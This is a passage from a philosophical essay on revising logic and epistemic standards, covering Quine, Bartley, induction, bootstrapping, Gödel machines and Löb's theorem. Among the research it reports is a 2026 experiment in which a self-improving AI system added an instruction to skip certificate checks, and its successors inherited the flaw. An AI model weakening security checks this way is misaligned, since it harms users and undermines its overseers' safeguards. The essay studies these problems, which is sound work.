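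But even if a statement could guide Harry directly, he would have to understand it. He has some grasp of "all", since he can look at a tray and report that all the biscuits on it are chocolate, but he does not see that this commits him to anything about a particular biscuit. The statement that all universal statements imply their instances contains the word "all", which Harry will understand in his own weak sense, so he cannot learn the stronger sense from it. If he understood "all" as we do, he would already be committed to the rule and would only be noticing that commitment. Boghossian and Wright extend this point to every logical word that a speaker cannot explain without using the word itself or an equivalent.

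A coach's examples might still change Harry's habits. But Devitt and Roberts consider the change rational because Harry chose the lessons on the basis of having accepted the rule, and that is less clear if he does not understand the rule before the lessons.

Boghossian and Wright then address the cases that Cohnitz and Nicolai left open, in which someone wants to give up a rule. Suppose a scientist derives a prediction from her theory, the prediction fails, and she blames one of the rules of inference she used. To know that there is a problem, she must trust her derivation of the false prediction. If that derivation used the suspect rule, distrusting the rule removes her grounds for thinking that anything went wrong.

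Joshua Schechter suggested that such testimony can be good enough. If a witness called Fred says "I am unreliable", we can conclude that he is. If he were reliable, what he says would be true, so he would be unreliable. Boghossian and Wright replied that the scientist's case is different because the fault could lie in her theory or her observations. If the rule is sound, her derivation shows only that one of these is wrong, so she can't conclude that the rule is bad whether or not it is sound.

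A reasoner can test most rules without relying on them by writing the suspect rule down as an extra premise, which she can later give up like any other, and reasoning only with modus ponens and substitution. She cannot do this for the rules she uses to run the test. She also cannot eliminate those rules through a long series of small repairs, as an admirer of Neurath might hope. Suppose she restricts modus ponens, which lets her infer Q from P and "if P then Q", to cases where P is not itself a conditional. The new rule still allows her to infer Q whenever certain conditions hold, so to use it she must still apply a general statement to a case and draw the conclusion.

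If this is right, Quine's claim is false as a claim about everything at once, but true of much more of logic than Kripke's slogan against "adopting" a logic suggests. Boghossian and Wright acknowledge that the argument does not explain how we know these ways of reasoning are sound. It shows only that nobody can coherently argue for abandoning them altogether. Fairbank and Hlobil reach a similar verdict on the debate as a whole. They think the idea of adopting whatever logic one finds correct is probably indefensible in full generality, and that its supporters should look for a more modest version.

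### Is it ever rational to change one's logic?

Hofweber (2021), in *The unrevisability of logic*, defends the much stronger conclusion that someone who uses a logic and endorses it on reflection could never have better reasons, by their own standards, for replacing it than for keeping it. He grants that people can change their logic, for example after brainwashing or a bad argument.

If a friend urged Hofweber to become an intuitionist and stop using double negation elimination, he could answer her with a short proof. Suppose that "not not P" is true. Then not not P, so P follows by double negation elimination, and "P" is true. So whenever "not not P" is true, "P" is true too, which means the rule is valid. The proof has no premises, and Hofweber thinks that nothing could support a conclusion more strongly and that any reasons his friend gives will be weaker.

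The proof is rule-circular, since it uses the rule it defends. Hartry Field argues that once someone proposes a reasonable alternative to a rule, we may no longer rely on the rule to dismiss that alternative. Hofweber replies that on this principle we would have to give up most of what we believe, because philosophers have proposed alternatives to nearly all of it, such as the hypothesis that we live in a simulation. He thinks he may use the best tools he has, which currently include double negation elimination.

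Some paradoxes lead many logicians to conclude that one of the rules of logic, or one of the rules for the word "true", must be given up. One such paradox uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then if it is true, Santa exists, so by modus ponens Santa exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa exists. That is what the sentence says, so it is true, and Santa exists. The same argument would prove anything, including that Santa does not exist.

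Hofweber keeps all the rules and changes the idea of validity. "Bears are dangerous" is true even though a declawed baby bear is harmless, and hearing that a bear is nearby entitles us to be afraid until we learn that it is a baby. He suggests that valid rules likewise preserve truth in general, but with exceptions. A proof entitles us to its conclusion, but we lose that entitlement if we see that the argument leads both to some statement and to its denial. Ordinary people do seem to react this way, laughing at the proof about Santa but continuing to use modus ponens. Hofweber adds that stricter rules would only let them prove less.

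This explains how a person can live with a paradox, but it makes the proof about double negation less decisive. The Santa argument also needs almost no premises, only the fact about what the sentence says, and Hofweber rejects its conclusion. Someone who knows that her rules can together lead to a false conclusion might reasonably choose to prove less in return for rules without exceptions. Hofweber would answer that the proof about double negation has not itself led to a contradiction, so she has no reason to doubt it. But he assumes that a proof without premises outweighs everything else, which is part of what an intuitionist doubts.

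### Retraining a reasoner

These arguments are about people, so any consequence for AI systems is an inference from them. Devitt and Roberts mention that a mechanical calculator adds by rules built into its parts, without storing a statement of those rules, and that engineers can change built-in rules by changing the hardware. Developers can likewise change how an AI model infers by training it on new examples or editing the code around it, without the model first accepting or even understanding a statement of the new rule. If a model were in Harry's position, a line in its prompt saying that universal statements imply their instances would not help, but training on thousands of examples might well give it the habit of inferring those instances. If this inference is right, the adoption problem limits how a system can change its basic rules by reasoning, but does not limit changes made by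 retraining.

Whether such a change was rational is a separate question. Training could also give a model the habit of inferring P from "if P then Q" and Q, which is a fallacy, so the fact that training caused a habit is no evidence that there was a good reason for it. Devitt and Roberts would presumably look at why somebody chose the training, while Birman would deny that training counts as adoption. If the system chooses the training itself, it has to reason its way to that choice using the rules it already has. It might use modus ponens to conclude that it should stop using modus ponens, and then train the habit away. Even if the training worked, Boghossian and Wright's argument implies that the system would have undercut its own reason for doing it.

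## Can the commitment to criticism be open to criticism?

A person who cannot use argument to reject modus ponens might still promise to listen to criticism of anything, including the promise itself. In 1962 W. W. Bartley, an American student of the philosopher Karl Popper, based a theory of rationality on this kind of promise. Philosophers have debated ever since whether the theory contradicts itself, and have had much the same debate about Quine's claim that no statement is immune to revision.

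### The irrationalist's excuse

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper considered the rationalist who accepts only what argument or experience can support. Much like Ayer's criterion of meaning, this principle fails its own test, because neither argument nor experience supports it. Arguments impress only people who already care about arguments, so Popper concluded that rationalists start from "an irrational faith in reason". He recommended this faith on moral grounds, because he thought people who trust passion over argument end up settling disputes by force.

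Bartley thought Popper had given irrationalists an excuse. If a rationalist criticises a man for believing whatever a certain prophet tells him, the man can answer *tu quoque*, "you too". He can say that she also accepted something without a reason, so she has no right to object to what he accepted. Cíntora (2024), in *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined*, explains that if logic forces everyone to make one irrational commitment, people may apparently make whichever one they please. Agassi (2012), in *Critical Rationalism, Comprehensive or Qualified*, recalls that Bartley even called Popper a fideist, meaning someone who rests belief on faith, and that the quarrel caused ill feeling.

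Bartley responded by separating criticism from justification. If a position needs a justification, so does the reason offered for it, and so on forever, unless someone argues in a circle or accepts something without a reason. Criticism doesn't need such a stopping point. A traveller who cannot prove that her map is correct can still look for places where it doesn't match the road. She relies on her eyesight to do this, but she can have her eyes tested later.

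Bartley thought a person can rationally hold a position without any justification if she keeps it open to criticism and it has survived severe examination. He called this pancritical rationalism and applied it to every position a rationalist holds, including pancritical rationalism itself. The prophet's follower can no longer say "you too", because the rationalist has not put anything beyond criticism.

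### Post's paradox

The trouble came from applying the theory to itself. In the second edition of his book, in 1984, Bartley set out a paradox that he drew from the work of another American philosopher, John Post:

1. Call this claim A: every rationally held position, including this one, is open to criticism.
2. A implies a further claim, B: A is open to criticism.
3. Suppose someone criticises B by showing that it is false. Since A implies B, A must be false too.
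4. But showing that A is false is a criticism of A, so A was open to criticism after all. That is what B says, so B is true.
5. Any refutation of B would therefore confirm it, which means that B is not open to criticism. But a rationalist who holds A also has to hold B, so she holds a position that nobody can criticise, and A is false.

Something similar happens if an office labels a box "this box accepts complaints" and an employee drops in a note complaining that the box doesn't accept complaints. According to Bartley's summary, quoted in the mailing-list post *The retreat to commitment*, Post thought B is demonstrably true even though nobody can criticise it.

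Bartley replied that his theory was about people, not statements. He wrote that no statement is rational or irrational in itself, and that what matters is how somebody holds it and how people have examined it. He also suggested that logicians could treat the problem like other paradoxes of self-reference, such as "this sentence is false". His point about people is more helpful, because someone who believes B can be willing to hear objections to it even if none can succeed.

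### What counts as open to criticism?

In 2022 the Slovak philosopher Miloš Taliga argued that the paradox depends on what "open to criticism" means. If it means that someone can show the position to be false, the paradox follows. But then no true position is open to criticism, and A amounts to the absurd claim that every rationally held position is false. If it means only that someone can argue against the position, perhaps unsuccessfully, there is no paradox, because B is open to criticism even if every argument against it fails. Taliga defines a position as criticisable if people can derive consequences from it and check whether these conflict with values they prefer, such as truth over falsity or justice over injustice.

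Cíntora accepts that this removes the paradox but thinks it makes rationality too easy. He imagines a creationist who considers the evidence against a literal reading of Genesis and explains it all away with ad hoc hypotheses. If the creationist values agreement with Genesis more than avoiding such hypotheses, his belief seems to pass Taliga's test.

Taliga (2026), in *On comprehensively critical rationalism, relativism, and fake criticism*, replies that the creationist only pretends to criticise his belief, because he is trying to save it rather than refute it. Taliga adds that a position is not rational just because it can be criticised, and that criticism requires certain values, including objective truth, admitting that one may be wrong, and charity, which means stating an opponent's view in its strongest form before attacking it. Someone who rejects these values is not engaged in criticism,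 just as someone who ignores the rules of chess is not playing chess.

This is a reasonable account of criticism, but the creationist can now say that Taliga also starts from values he cannot justify. Taliga admits this and says he only guesses that his values are better. He invites people to criticise them, for example by showing that pursuing one value defeats another. His values therefore differ from dogmas in how he treats them, which is what Bartley had said mattered.

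Cíntora also objects that nobody can criticise the practice of giving arguments and evidence without giving arguments or evidence. Bartley himself called the value of argument an "absolute presupposition" of critical argument. Taliga answers that people can criticise everything, but not all at once, because they must leave some things unquestioned while they criticise others. That works for maps and eyesight, but it is hard to see what anyone would use to criticise argument itself. The adoption problem raises the same difficulty for basic rules of inference. Popper would call starting from argument a dogma, and Bartley's followers call it a rational presupposition. Cíntora suspects that the choice between the two may be a matter of taste.

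### Arguing oneself out of rationalism

Bartley accepted that someone might one day argue him out of his rationalism, just as a democracy can vote to become a dictatorship. *A Dilemma for Bartley's Pancritical Rationalism* (Hauptli, 1991) uses this admission to argue against him. A pancritical rationalist must accept any criticism only tentatively, because she has to stay open to replies. Suppose she meets a criticism of pancritical rationalism that she cannot answer. If she gives up the critical approach, she will stop looking for replies, so she has not accepted the criticism tentatively. If she keeps the approach, she shows that she was committed to it regardless of any criticism. If she denies that such a criticism is possible, she puts her rationalism beyond criticism.

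Giving up pancritical rationalism is different from giving up criticism, but Hauptli treats them as the same. Someone who finds Post's paradox convincing can drop claim A and still listen to an objection to the paradox later. Hauptli's argument applies to a person who concludes that she should stop listening altogether, because if she were wrong, she could no longer correct the mistake. But the possibility of such a mistake does not make it irrational to listen in the meantime.

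### Is Quine's claim revisable?

Quine's claim that no statement is immune to revision is itself a statement, so it seems to apply to itself. The American philosopher Jerrold Katz argued in 1998 that this makes Quine's theory of knowledge incoherent. Tamminga and Verhaegh explain in *Katz's Revisability Paradox Dissolved* that Katz attributed three principles to Quine. Noncontradiction governs when we must revise our beliefs, universal revisability governs which ones we may revise, and simplicity governs how we should revise them.

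Katz thought that every argument for revising a belief uses all three principles as premises. An argument that one of them is false would therefore contradict one of its own premises, so it could not be sound. Katz wrote that anyone who argues this way "saws off the limb on which the argument rests". Quine would then have to say that his principles are revisable and also that nobody can revise them.

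But people often refute an assumption by using it. To prove that there is no largest whole number, we suppose that there is one, add 1 to it and get a larger number. Elstein (2007), in *A new revisability paradox*, notes that the same technique would work against universal revisability. The technique would not work against noncontradiction, because it depends on that principle.

In 2006, the Australian philosopher Mark Colyvan had offered a more general answer to Katz. He argued that if logic itself is open to revision, we should test a change by asking whether people can defend their new position afterwards, not whether the old logic provides a sound argument for it. Colyvan thought that they always can, since every statement follows from itself, and he compared this to the way people defend an axiom. Elstein adds a less trivial defence, which is that the old principles forbade contradictions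 but led to one, the new principles do not have this problem, and neither set prohibits the change.

Elstein then looked for a belief that, once given up, leaves a person with a standard by which giving it up was unjustified. He found one in the modest claim that experience can justify revising *some* beliefs. Suppose an experience leads a woman to deny this. She now believes that no experience can justify a change of belief, so by her new standard, her own experience did not justify changing her mind. Since she could have foreseen this, the modest claim is not revisable, and Quine's universal claim is false.

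Colyvan compared giving up universal revisability to voting democratically for a dictatorship, which is unwise but not paradoxical. Elstein replies that denying the modest claim is more like saying that the vote makes the dictatorship legitimate. If governments get their legitimacy from democracy, a dictatorship has none, and if they don't, the vote cannot make it legitimate.

This argument is strong if revising a claim means coming to deny it. But the woman might stop believing the modest claim without denying it. Her new position would then neither support the change nor count against it.

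Baumann (2017), in *Is Everything Revisable?*, counts merely giving up a belief as a revision, provided that the person has good reasons, and still concludes that universal revisability is false. He distinguishes two readings of it. On the wide reading, people could revise every statement at once, like sailors who remove all the planks of Neurath's ship together. On the narrow reading, they could revise any given statement at some time, as the sailors can replace any given plank. Baumann rejects both readings for the same reason:

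1. Suppose that universal revisability is true. Whatever is possible is necessarily possible, according to a system of modal logic called S5. So universal revisability is necessarily true.
2. Nobody who considers a necessary truth of this kind could have a good reason to give it up.
3. So nobody can revise universal revisability. But then it is false, since it says that people can revise everything.

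Colyvan objected that S5 is too strong for reasoning about knowledge and belief. For example, if "possible" means that people could reach a view from their present beliefs by reasonable steps, there may be no reasonable way back to the beliefs they started with. Baumann answers that the objection does not apply because he means ordinary possibility.

Baumann's assumption about good reasons is more doubtful. He considers an eighteenth-century mathematician who rejected Fermat's conjecture, a necessary truth, and says the mathematician might be blameless but would still lack a good reason. That sets a very high standard for good reasons. Suppose universal revisability were true and Baumann's argument contained an unnoticed mistake. A careful reader who found the argument convincing would seem to have a good reason to give up a necessary truth.

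### A claim and a policy

One way to save Quine's position is to narrow it. Resnik and Orlandi (2003), in *Holistic Realism*, propose that no statement of *science* is immune to revision, where science includes mathematics and logic but not the norms of method. They think people can still change those norms by using one to argue against another. For instance, physicists argued against requiring theories to be deterministic because the requirement stood in the way of explaining what quantum mechanics explains.

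Quine argued that no sentence is true by definition in a way that protects it from revision. Elstein warns that if norms are exempt from revision, an opponent can reply that calling "all vixens are female" true by definition expresses a norm never to revise that sentence.

Tamminga and Verhaegh's better solution is to treat Quine's principles as properties of a procedure for revising beliefs, not as beliefs that the procedure revises. They illustrate this with a formal system that ranks a person's beliefs by how reluctant she is to give them up. Suppose a cook believes that her thermometer works and that water boils at about 100 degrees in her kitchen, but the thermometer reads 80 in boiling water. If she is less reluctant to give up her belief about the thermometer, the procedure drops that belief.

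The procedure works the same way whether or not the cook believes the sentence "every belief is revisable". Adding this sentence to her beliefs would not make it true, because the procedure might still protect some other belief from revision forever. Carroll's Tortoise likewise accepted a rule as a sentence without using it to draw conclusions. People can also change the procedure, but only by replacing it with another. In this formal system, for example, they can drop a law of classical logic only by switching to a system with a weaker logic.

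The same distinction helps Bartley. If "open to criticism" means that a criticism could succeed, Post's paradox refutes the claim that every rationally held position is open to criticism. But a rationalist can give up that claim and keep a policy of listening to anyone who criticises any of her rules, including this one, and reconsidering the rule if she cannot answer. A policy is not true or false, so it cannot imply its own falsehood. It also does not assume that every rule could turn out to be wrong. She can listen to an objection to modus ponens without supposing that it could succeed.

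There is also a reason to adopt the policy. In *Why advocate pancritical rationalism?*, Rowbottom and Bueno (2009) argue that if some methods do track the truth, a critical rationalist is better off than a dogmatist, even if she cannot justify her belief that they do. Presumably this is because she can look for those methods, while the dogmatist has to hope he already has them. The prophet's follower may still refuse to listen to criticism, but he can't excuse himself by saying that the critical rationalist refuses too.

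The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos complained that Bartley's position was empty, because there is little point in calling a position criticisable without saying what form the criticism might take. His complaint applies to the policy too. A physician could sincerely promise to listen to every criticism of her remedy, but the promise would mean little until she said what results among treated and untreated patients would make her stop prescribing it.

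## How can an old standard judge its own replacement?

Suppose the physician has said which results would make her stop prescribing her remedy. A colleague then suggests a different rule for when to stop. If she judges the new rule by the old one, any fault in the old rule may lead her to accept a bad replacement or reject a good one. If she sets the old rule aside first, she seems to have no basis for judging the new one, and the change looks arbitrary.

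David Hume found a similar dilemma in induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains that he thought a deductive argument for induction would have the wrong kind of conclusion, while an argument from experience would be circular.

### Two rules with the same record

The philosopher Max Black thought that a circular argument could still support induction. According to Salmon's *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* (1957), Black argued that an inductive rule has usually succeeded in the past, under varied conditions, so it will probably succeed next time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls this argument rule-circular because it uses the rule it defends. A premise-circular argument is worse because its conclusion is one of its premises. Black also pointed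 out that a long run of failures would have counted against the rule, and he inferred that a long run of successes must count in its favour.

Salmon replied with counter-induction, a rule for expecting the opposite of what has usually happened. Suppose people have used induction and counter-induction to answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the two rules disagreed every time. The table shows what each rule implies about its own next prediction.

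| Record so far | Induction, applied to itself | Counter-induction, applied to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Induction right 90 times, counter-induction right 10 times | It has usually succeeded, so it will succeed | It has usually failed, so it will succeed |
| Induction right 10 times, counter-induction right 90 times | It has usually failed, so it will fail | It has usually succeeded, so it will fail |

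Black was right that induction could have failed its own test. But counter-induction passes and fails its own test in exactly the same circumstances, so such tests cannot help anyone choose between them. Salmon's explanation is that 90 past successes are evidence of future success only if induction is already a good rule. A sceptic could take the same successes as a sign that induction is "running out of luck". Justifying each rule by a higher-level rule does not help either. The University of Lisbon's *The Problem of Induction* reports Brian Skyrms's objection that a counter-inductivist can build the same hierarchy.

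The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers that a way of reasoning is acceptable until somebody gives a specific reason to doubt it. People can check their memories only by remembering how earlier checks came out, which seems harmless, but counter-induction has typically led to false conclusions. This is a fair reply for people who already use induction, but past failures count against counter-induction only if we reason inductively from them. A community of counter-inductivists could presume its own rule acceptable and treat each failure as a reason to expect the rule to succeed next time.

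Salmon preferred an argument that does not use either rule to judge itself. He borrowed Herbert Feigl's distinction between validating a rule, by deriving it from rules people already accept, and vindicating it, by showing that it suits their aim. Reichenbach's wager vindicates the straight rule, but a simple counter-inductive rule has no such defence. If the proportion of white balls has a limit of 0.9, the counter-inductive estimates approach 0.1. We can show that this rule fails using only deductive logic and the aim of finding the limit. The argument still depends on a standard we trust, but that standard is neither of the rules being judged.

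### Magazines that rate themselves

Although self-approval is poor evidence for a method, its absence is a serious objection. David Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, imagined several consumer magazines that each rank consumer magazines, so that readers must already know which one to trust to find out which one to trust. Lewis called a method "immodest" if, when we use it to estimate the accuracy of methods, it comes out at least as accurate as any rival. This is easy to achieve. In an example he took from Stephen Barker, a crystal gazer looks into her ball to find out whether crystal gazing is reliable, and sees the answer "Yes". But if a method is *not* immodest, someone who wants accuracy and follows the method consistently should switch to a rival that it rates as more accurate.

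Rival methods can easily all be immodest, each rating itself above the others. Suppose Ana puts the chance of rain at 70% and Ben puts it at 20%. They count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and measure a forecast's error by squaring its distance from the outcome. By Ana's estimate, her forecast has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and Ben's has 0.46. By Ben's estimate, his own has 0.16 and Ana's has 0.41. Each should therefore keep their own forecast, even though the comparison has taught neither of them anything about the weather.

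The result also depends on how they measure accuracy. If they don't square the distance between forecast and outcome, Ana expects an error of 0.42 from forecasting 70% but only 0.30 from forecasting 100%. She therefore expects a forecast of certain rain to be more accurate, even though she isn't certain it will rain.

Lewis found a more troubling case among methods Carnap had described for estimating proportions. Each method adds λ imaginary items to the real sample, divided equally among the possible kinds. After 7 white balls in 10 draws, for example, λ = 10 gives an estimate of (7 + 5)/20, or 60%, while λ = 0 gives Reichenbach's 70%. Lewis proved that, by a measure of accuracy Carnap had used, exactly one of these methods is immodest for any sample. But if every ball so far has been white, that method is λ = 0, and using it after a single white ball means being certain that the next will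 be white. In this case, requiring immodesty excludes every sensible method in the family and leaves an absurd one. Lewis kept the requirement and suggested a different measure of accuracy or a wider choice of methods.

Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, applied a similar idea to the view that people should give ground when an equally well-informed adviser disagrees with them. If the adviser thinks people should hold firm instead, anyone who follows the view must give ground on the view itself, and may end up with instructions both to give ground and to hold firm. Elga concluded that such a view has to make an exception for itself, and he did not think the exception arbitrary. He compared the view to a magazine that recommends certain toasters, which cannot consistently add that a rival magazine with contrary recommendations is better. Blessenohl, in *Self-Exempting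 Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, argues that Elga has not found an independent reason for the exception.

Elga may be right about what a method can coherently recommend while somebody relies on it completely. But people can still leave a method that recommends a rival, and Lewis says they should. So an old standard can sometimes give someone who trusts it a good reason to replace it. A reader whose magazine recommends a better one will switch, but the crystal gazer will keep using her ball, so where such a person ends up depends on the standard she started with.

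### Checking a gauge by its own readings

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, discusses Jonathan Vogel's example of a driver, Roxanne, who has no idea whether her fuel gauge is reliable. She sees that it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full and infers that the gauge was right this time. After doing this on many days, she concludes that the gauge is always right. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Roxanne would reach the same conclusion if the gauge were stuck on "full".

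Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge happens to be reliable, reliabilism seems to imply that each of Roxanne's steps is justified, and so is her conclusion. Stewart Cohen showed that other theories have the same problem if they let a source justify beliefs before anyone has a reason to think the source reliable. A theory could forbid bootstrapping by requiring that reason first, but James Van Cleve argued that a theory this strict leads to scepticism, presumably because the first reason would itself have to come from some source.

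Titelbaum thinks Roxanne's mistake is to conduct a "no-lose investigation". She knows in advance that her readings might support the gauge but could never count against it. He compares her to a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any, and otherwise to invent convincing ones. Even if the stories are true, hearing them should not settle the question for the king. A dipstick in the tank would be a better test for Roxanne, because it could show that the gauge was wrong.

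We cannot always find an independent way to check a standard. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) imagines checking a large sample of beliefs based on the senses and finding that 97% were true. But to check whether there was a goldfinch outside the window, someone has to look, or look at a photograph, or read an instrument, and all of these use the senses. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. The reliability of the senses is not one of the argument's premises, but we must rely on it in practice to accept them.

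Alston held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. If seeing a goldfinch is enough to justify believing that one is there, we do not first have to justify the belief that eyesight is reliable. The argument would not persuade someone who really doubted her senses. It also cannot give what Alston called "full reflective assurance", which requires a person to show that she is justified in accepting every premise she relies on. If she keeps asking what justifies the premises, she soon returns to the reliability of her senses.

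Alston's defence is reasonable, but it works only if the senses actually justify beliefs, and a crystal gazer could defend her ball the same way. The senses' advantage is that they can contradict one another. Roxanne was bound to find that 100% of her readings were correct, while Alston's imaginary investigator found that 3% of the beliefs were false. A second look can correct the first, but it won't reveal an error that every look shares.

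### A machine that waits for a proof

In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. The program starts with a utility function, a formula for how good an outcome is, and axioms describing its hardware, its code and whatever its designers know about its environment. One part of the program works on ordinary tasks. Another searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would lead to higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When the search finds a proof, the program makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

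Leaving the code alone would include the option to keep searching for something better. Schmidhuber could therefore prove that each rewrite is "globally optimal", meaning that waiting for an alternative is not worthwhile by the machine's own axioms and utility function.

This machine accepts one side of the dilemma, because every replacement has to pass the old standard. If an axiom wrongly states that the memory never fails, the machine might prove that it should delete its backups. It must also ignore good rewrites that it cannot prove to be good. Schmidhuber was not worried, since people could not do much either without such a proof. Physicians do adopt treatments without proof that they work, but the machine could do something similar by proving that a rewrite raises *expected* utility. (Some later systems based on this idea use tests instead of proofs.)

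### Löb's theorem

A more basic difficulty arises if the replacement will prove things for itself. Suppose a machine reasons in a formal system T, which includes arithmetic, and acts only when T proves that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule. It cannot foresee the successor's actions, so it tries to prove that all of them will be safe. It can show that the successor will act only if T proves the action safe. It then needs to infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe".

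A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks this step in most cases. It states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. The argument resembles the paradox about Santa Claus, with "provable" in place of "true":

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P". Using a technique of Gödel's, we can construct a sentence S that T shows to be equivalent to "if T proves S, then P".
2. If T proves S, it can also prove that it does so, because it can check the proof line by line. From these two results it can prove P.
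3. T can follow the reasoning in step 2, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
4. By combining this with the supposition in step 1, T proves "if T proves S, then P".
5. That is equivalent to S, so T proves S. By step 2, it also proves P.

If the formal system T could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove every sentence, including "0 = 1". A consistent system can prove that a sentence is true if provable only when it can already prove that sentence. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". A machine that relied on such a system could approve only those of its successor's actions that it had already proved safe, which largely defeats the purpose of building a better reasoner. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" for self-modifying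 AI in 2013.

Löb's theorem does not stop every rewrite by a Gödel machine, which could still prove directly that a new sorting routine gives the same results in less time. The theorem becomes an obstacle when the benefit of a rewrite depends on the successor's future proofs being correct. It does not contradict Lewis either, since he asked only that a method come out at least as accurate as its rivals, not that it prove itself free of error. Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would not be reassuring, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

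Several partial remedies exist:

- A stronger system can vouch for a weaker one. If we add the axiom "whatever T proves is true" to T, the new system can vouch for T, though not for itself. A machine with five such layers could build a successor with four, and so on, but after five successors the layers would run out. The standard axioms of set theory can also vouch for parts of themselves. They prove that any finite selection of them is consistent, but if they are consistent, they cannot prove this of all of them together.
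- Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the obstacle by itself. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of Löb's theorem for searches with a length limit, and uses it to good effect. If two copies of a program will each cooperate only after proving that the other will, both find the proof, provided the limit is high enough.
- A designer can weaken the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that common assumptions about knowledge and belief lead to contradictions through Löb's theorem, and proposes two logics that avoid this.
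- A reasoner can settle for confidence instead of proof. Garrabrant's market in mathematical sentences can come to trust its own future prices in this way. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a program which makes revisable estimates from arguments might also trust itself, though nobody yet knows exactly how such a program would work.

These remedies would help a machine trust a successor that uses the same axioms or weaker ones. If the successor uses stronger axioms, the original machine cannot verify its reasoning, though the successor may be able to verify the original's.

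### Replacing one part at a time

Someone can judge one part of an old standard by relying on its other parts, as Neurath's sailors replace one beam while relying on the others. The physician could reject her first method by judging it against her aim and her rules of inference, whether or not the method itself supported rejecting it. The dilemma depends on treating the old standard as a single thing that must be kept or set aside as a whole.

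The telescope example shows why it is also worth re-examining the old verdict. People had first checked the telescope by looking at ships with the naked eye. Once astronomers knew that the naked eye sees false rays around stars, they could have asked whether that check was still sound. It was, because false rays around stars are no reason to think that people misjudge ships in daylight. If the telescope had shown that people often misjudge ships in port, astronomers would have had to reopen the question. The re-examination was useful because it could have undermined the earlier check.

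Pu, Gao and colleagues warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that when an AI system changes how it improves itself, earlier safety checks may no longer apply. They describe an experiment on a system that could edit its own improvement procedure. The experimenters gave it tasks involving untrusted security certificates, and it added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

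Replacing a standard piece by piece fails when every piece has the same fault. Suppose a cook owns three thermometers that all read 5 degrees too high. She checks each against the other two, and they agree. If she buys an accurate one, it will read 5 degrees lower than the rest, and she will send it back. She will keep a new one that reads 5 degrees too high. She could replace all three this way without reducing the error, and each decision would still look right when she checked it against the new set. Testing them in boiling water would reveal the problem, because the boiling point does not depend on whatever made the thermometers read high.

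Titelbaum complains that writers on bootstrapping say little about what makes a check "independent". The thermometer example suggests that independence depends on whether the same cause could make both the standard and the check go wrong in the same way, so having several checks is not enough. Black once wrote that every inductive principle can be justified, but "not all at the same time", which is close to Neurath's picture. Salmon answered that tests of inductive rules soon rely on one rule, which is to count how often something has worked and expect more of the same. A person who tested ten rules in ten separate studies would still rely on that rule in every study.

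John Norton's *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* offers a more hopeful comparison. Six rods connected only by taut cords can stand up, even though no rod touches another and only three rest on the table. Norton thinks scientific claims can support one another in a similar way without vicious circularity. In *The Uniqueness of Domain-Specific Inductive Logics*, he adds that once a theory leads in evidence, scientists can use that theory to justify further inferences, which increases its lead. He expects this to favour a single theory as long as scientists keep exploring the evidence fully. If they stopped too soon, a theory that had gained its lead by mistake could presumably benefit in the same way.

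When outcomes arrive regularly, people can compare methods by their results, without relying on what each method implies about itself. *In Search for Optimal Methods* describes Gerhard Schurz's "meta-induction", which in its simplest form copies whichever available method has predicted best so far. It would copy induction if induction had a record of 90 successes to 10, unless a clairvoyant had been right 95 times, in which case it would copy the clairvoyant.

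Philosophers seldom have outcomes to count. A philosopher who doubts one intuition can test it against other intuitions or against an argument. But she often accepts the argument's premises because they seem right to her, so a shared fault in her intuitions could affect all her tests at once.

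## What makes early errors permanent?

Most early mistakes don't last, because later evidence conflicts with them. An error becomes permanent when something keeps that evidence from counting against it. For example, a physician might decide that any patient who doesn't recover can't have taken her remedy properly. She still sees the deaths, but she has a rule for dismissing each one as evidence against the remedy. Her rule is easy to spot, but others with the same effect are harder to notice, and some look like carefulness.

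### Beliefs that predict their critics

A belief system is self-sealing if its believers can use it to explain away any evidence or criticism against it. Conspiracy theories are the usual example. *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020) describes how a believer can always rescue such a theory by adding more conspirators. The believer can say that someone planted a contrary document, that someone bribed a witness, or that a newspaper that found nothing is part of the plot.

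Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes people who do not hear outsiders from people who distrust them. In an epistemic bubble, relevant voices are missing, often by accident. Someone who gets all his news from friends who love opera may never hear about developments in rap. Members of an echo chamber may hear outsiders but have learned to discount what outsiders say. Supplying the missing information can burst a bubble, but supplying it to an echo chamber may strengthen its members' beliefs.

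Nguyen gives the example of a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group, and that outsiders will therefore deny that the ghosts exist. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this technique "evidential preemption". Suppose a follower expects 99 out of 100 outsiders to deny the ghosts if they exist, and the same number if they don't. The denials are then equally likely either way, so hearing them doesn't change her odds that the ghosts exist. This can happen even if she started with a fairly open mind rather than a prior of zero.

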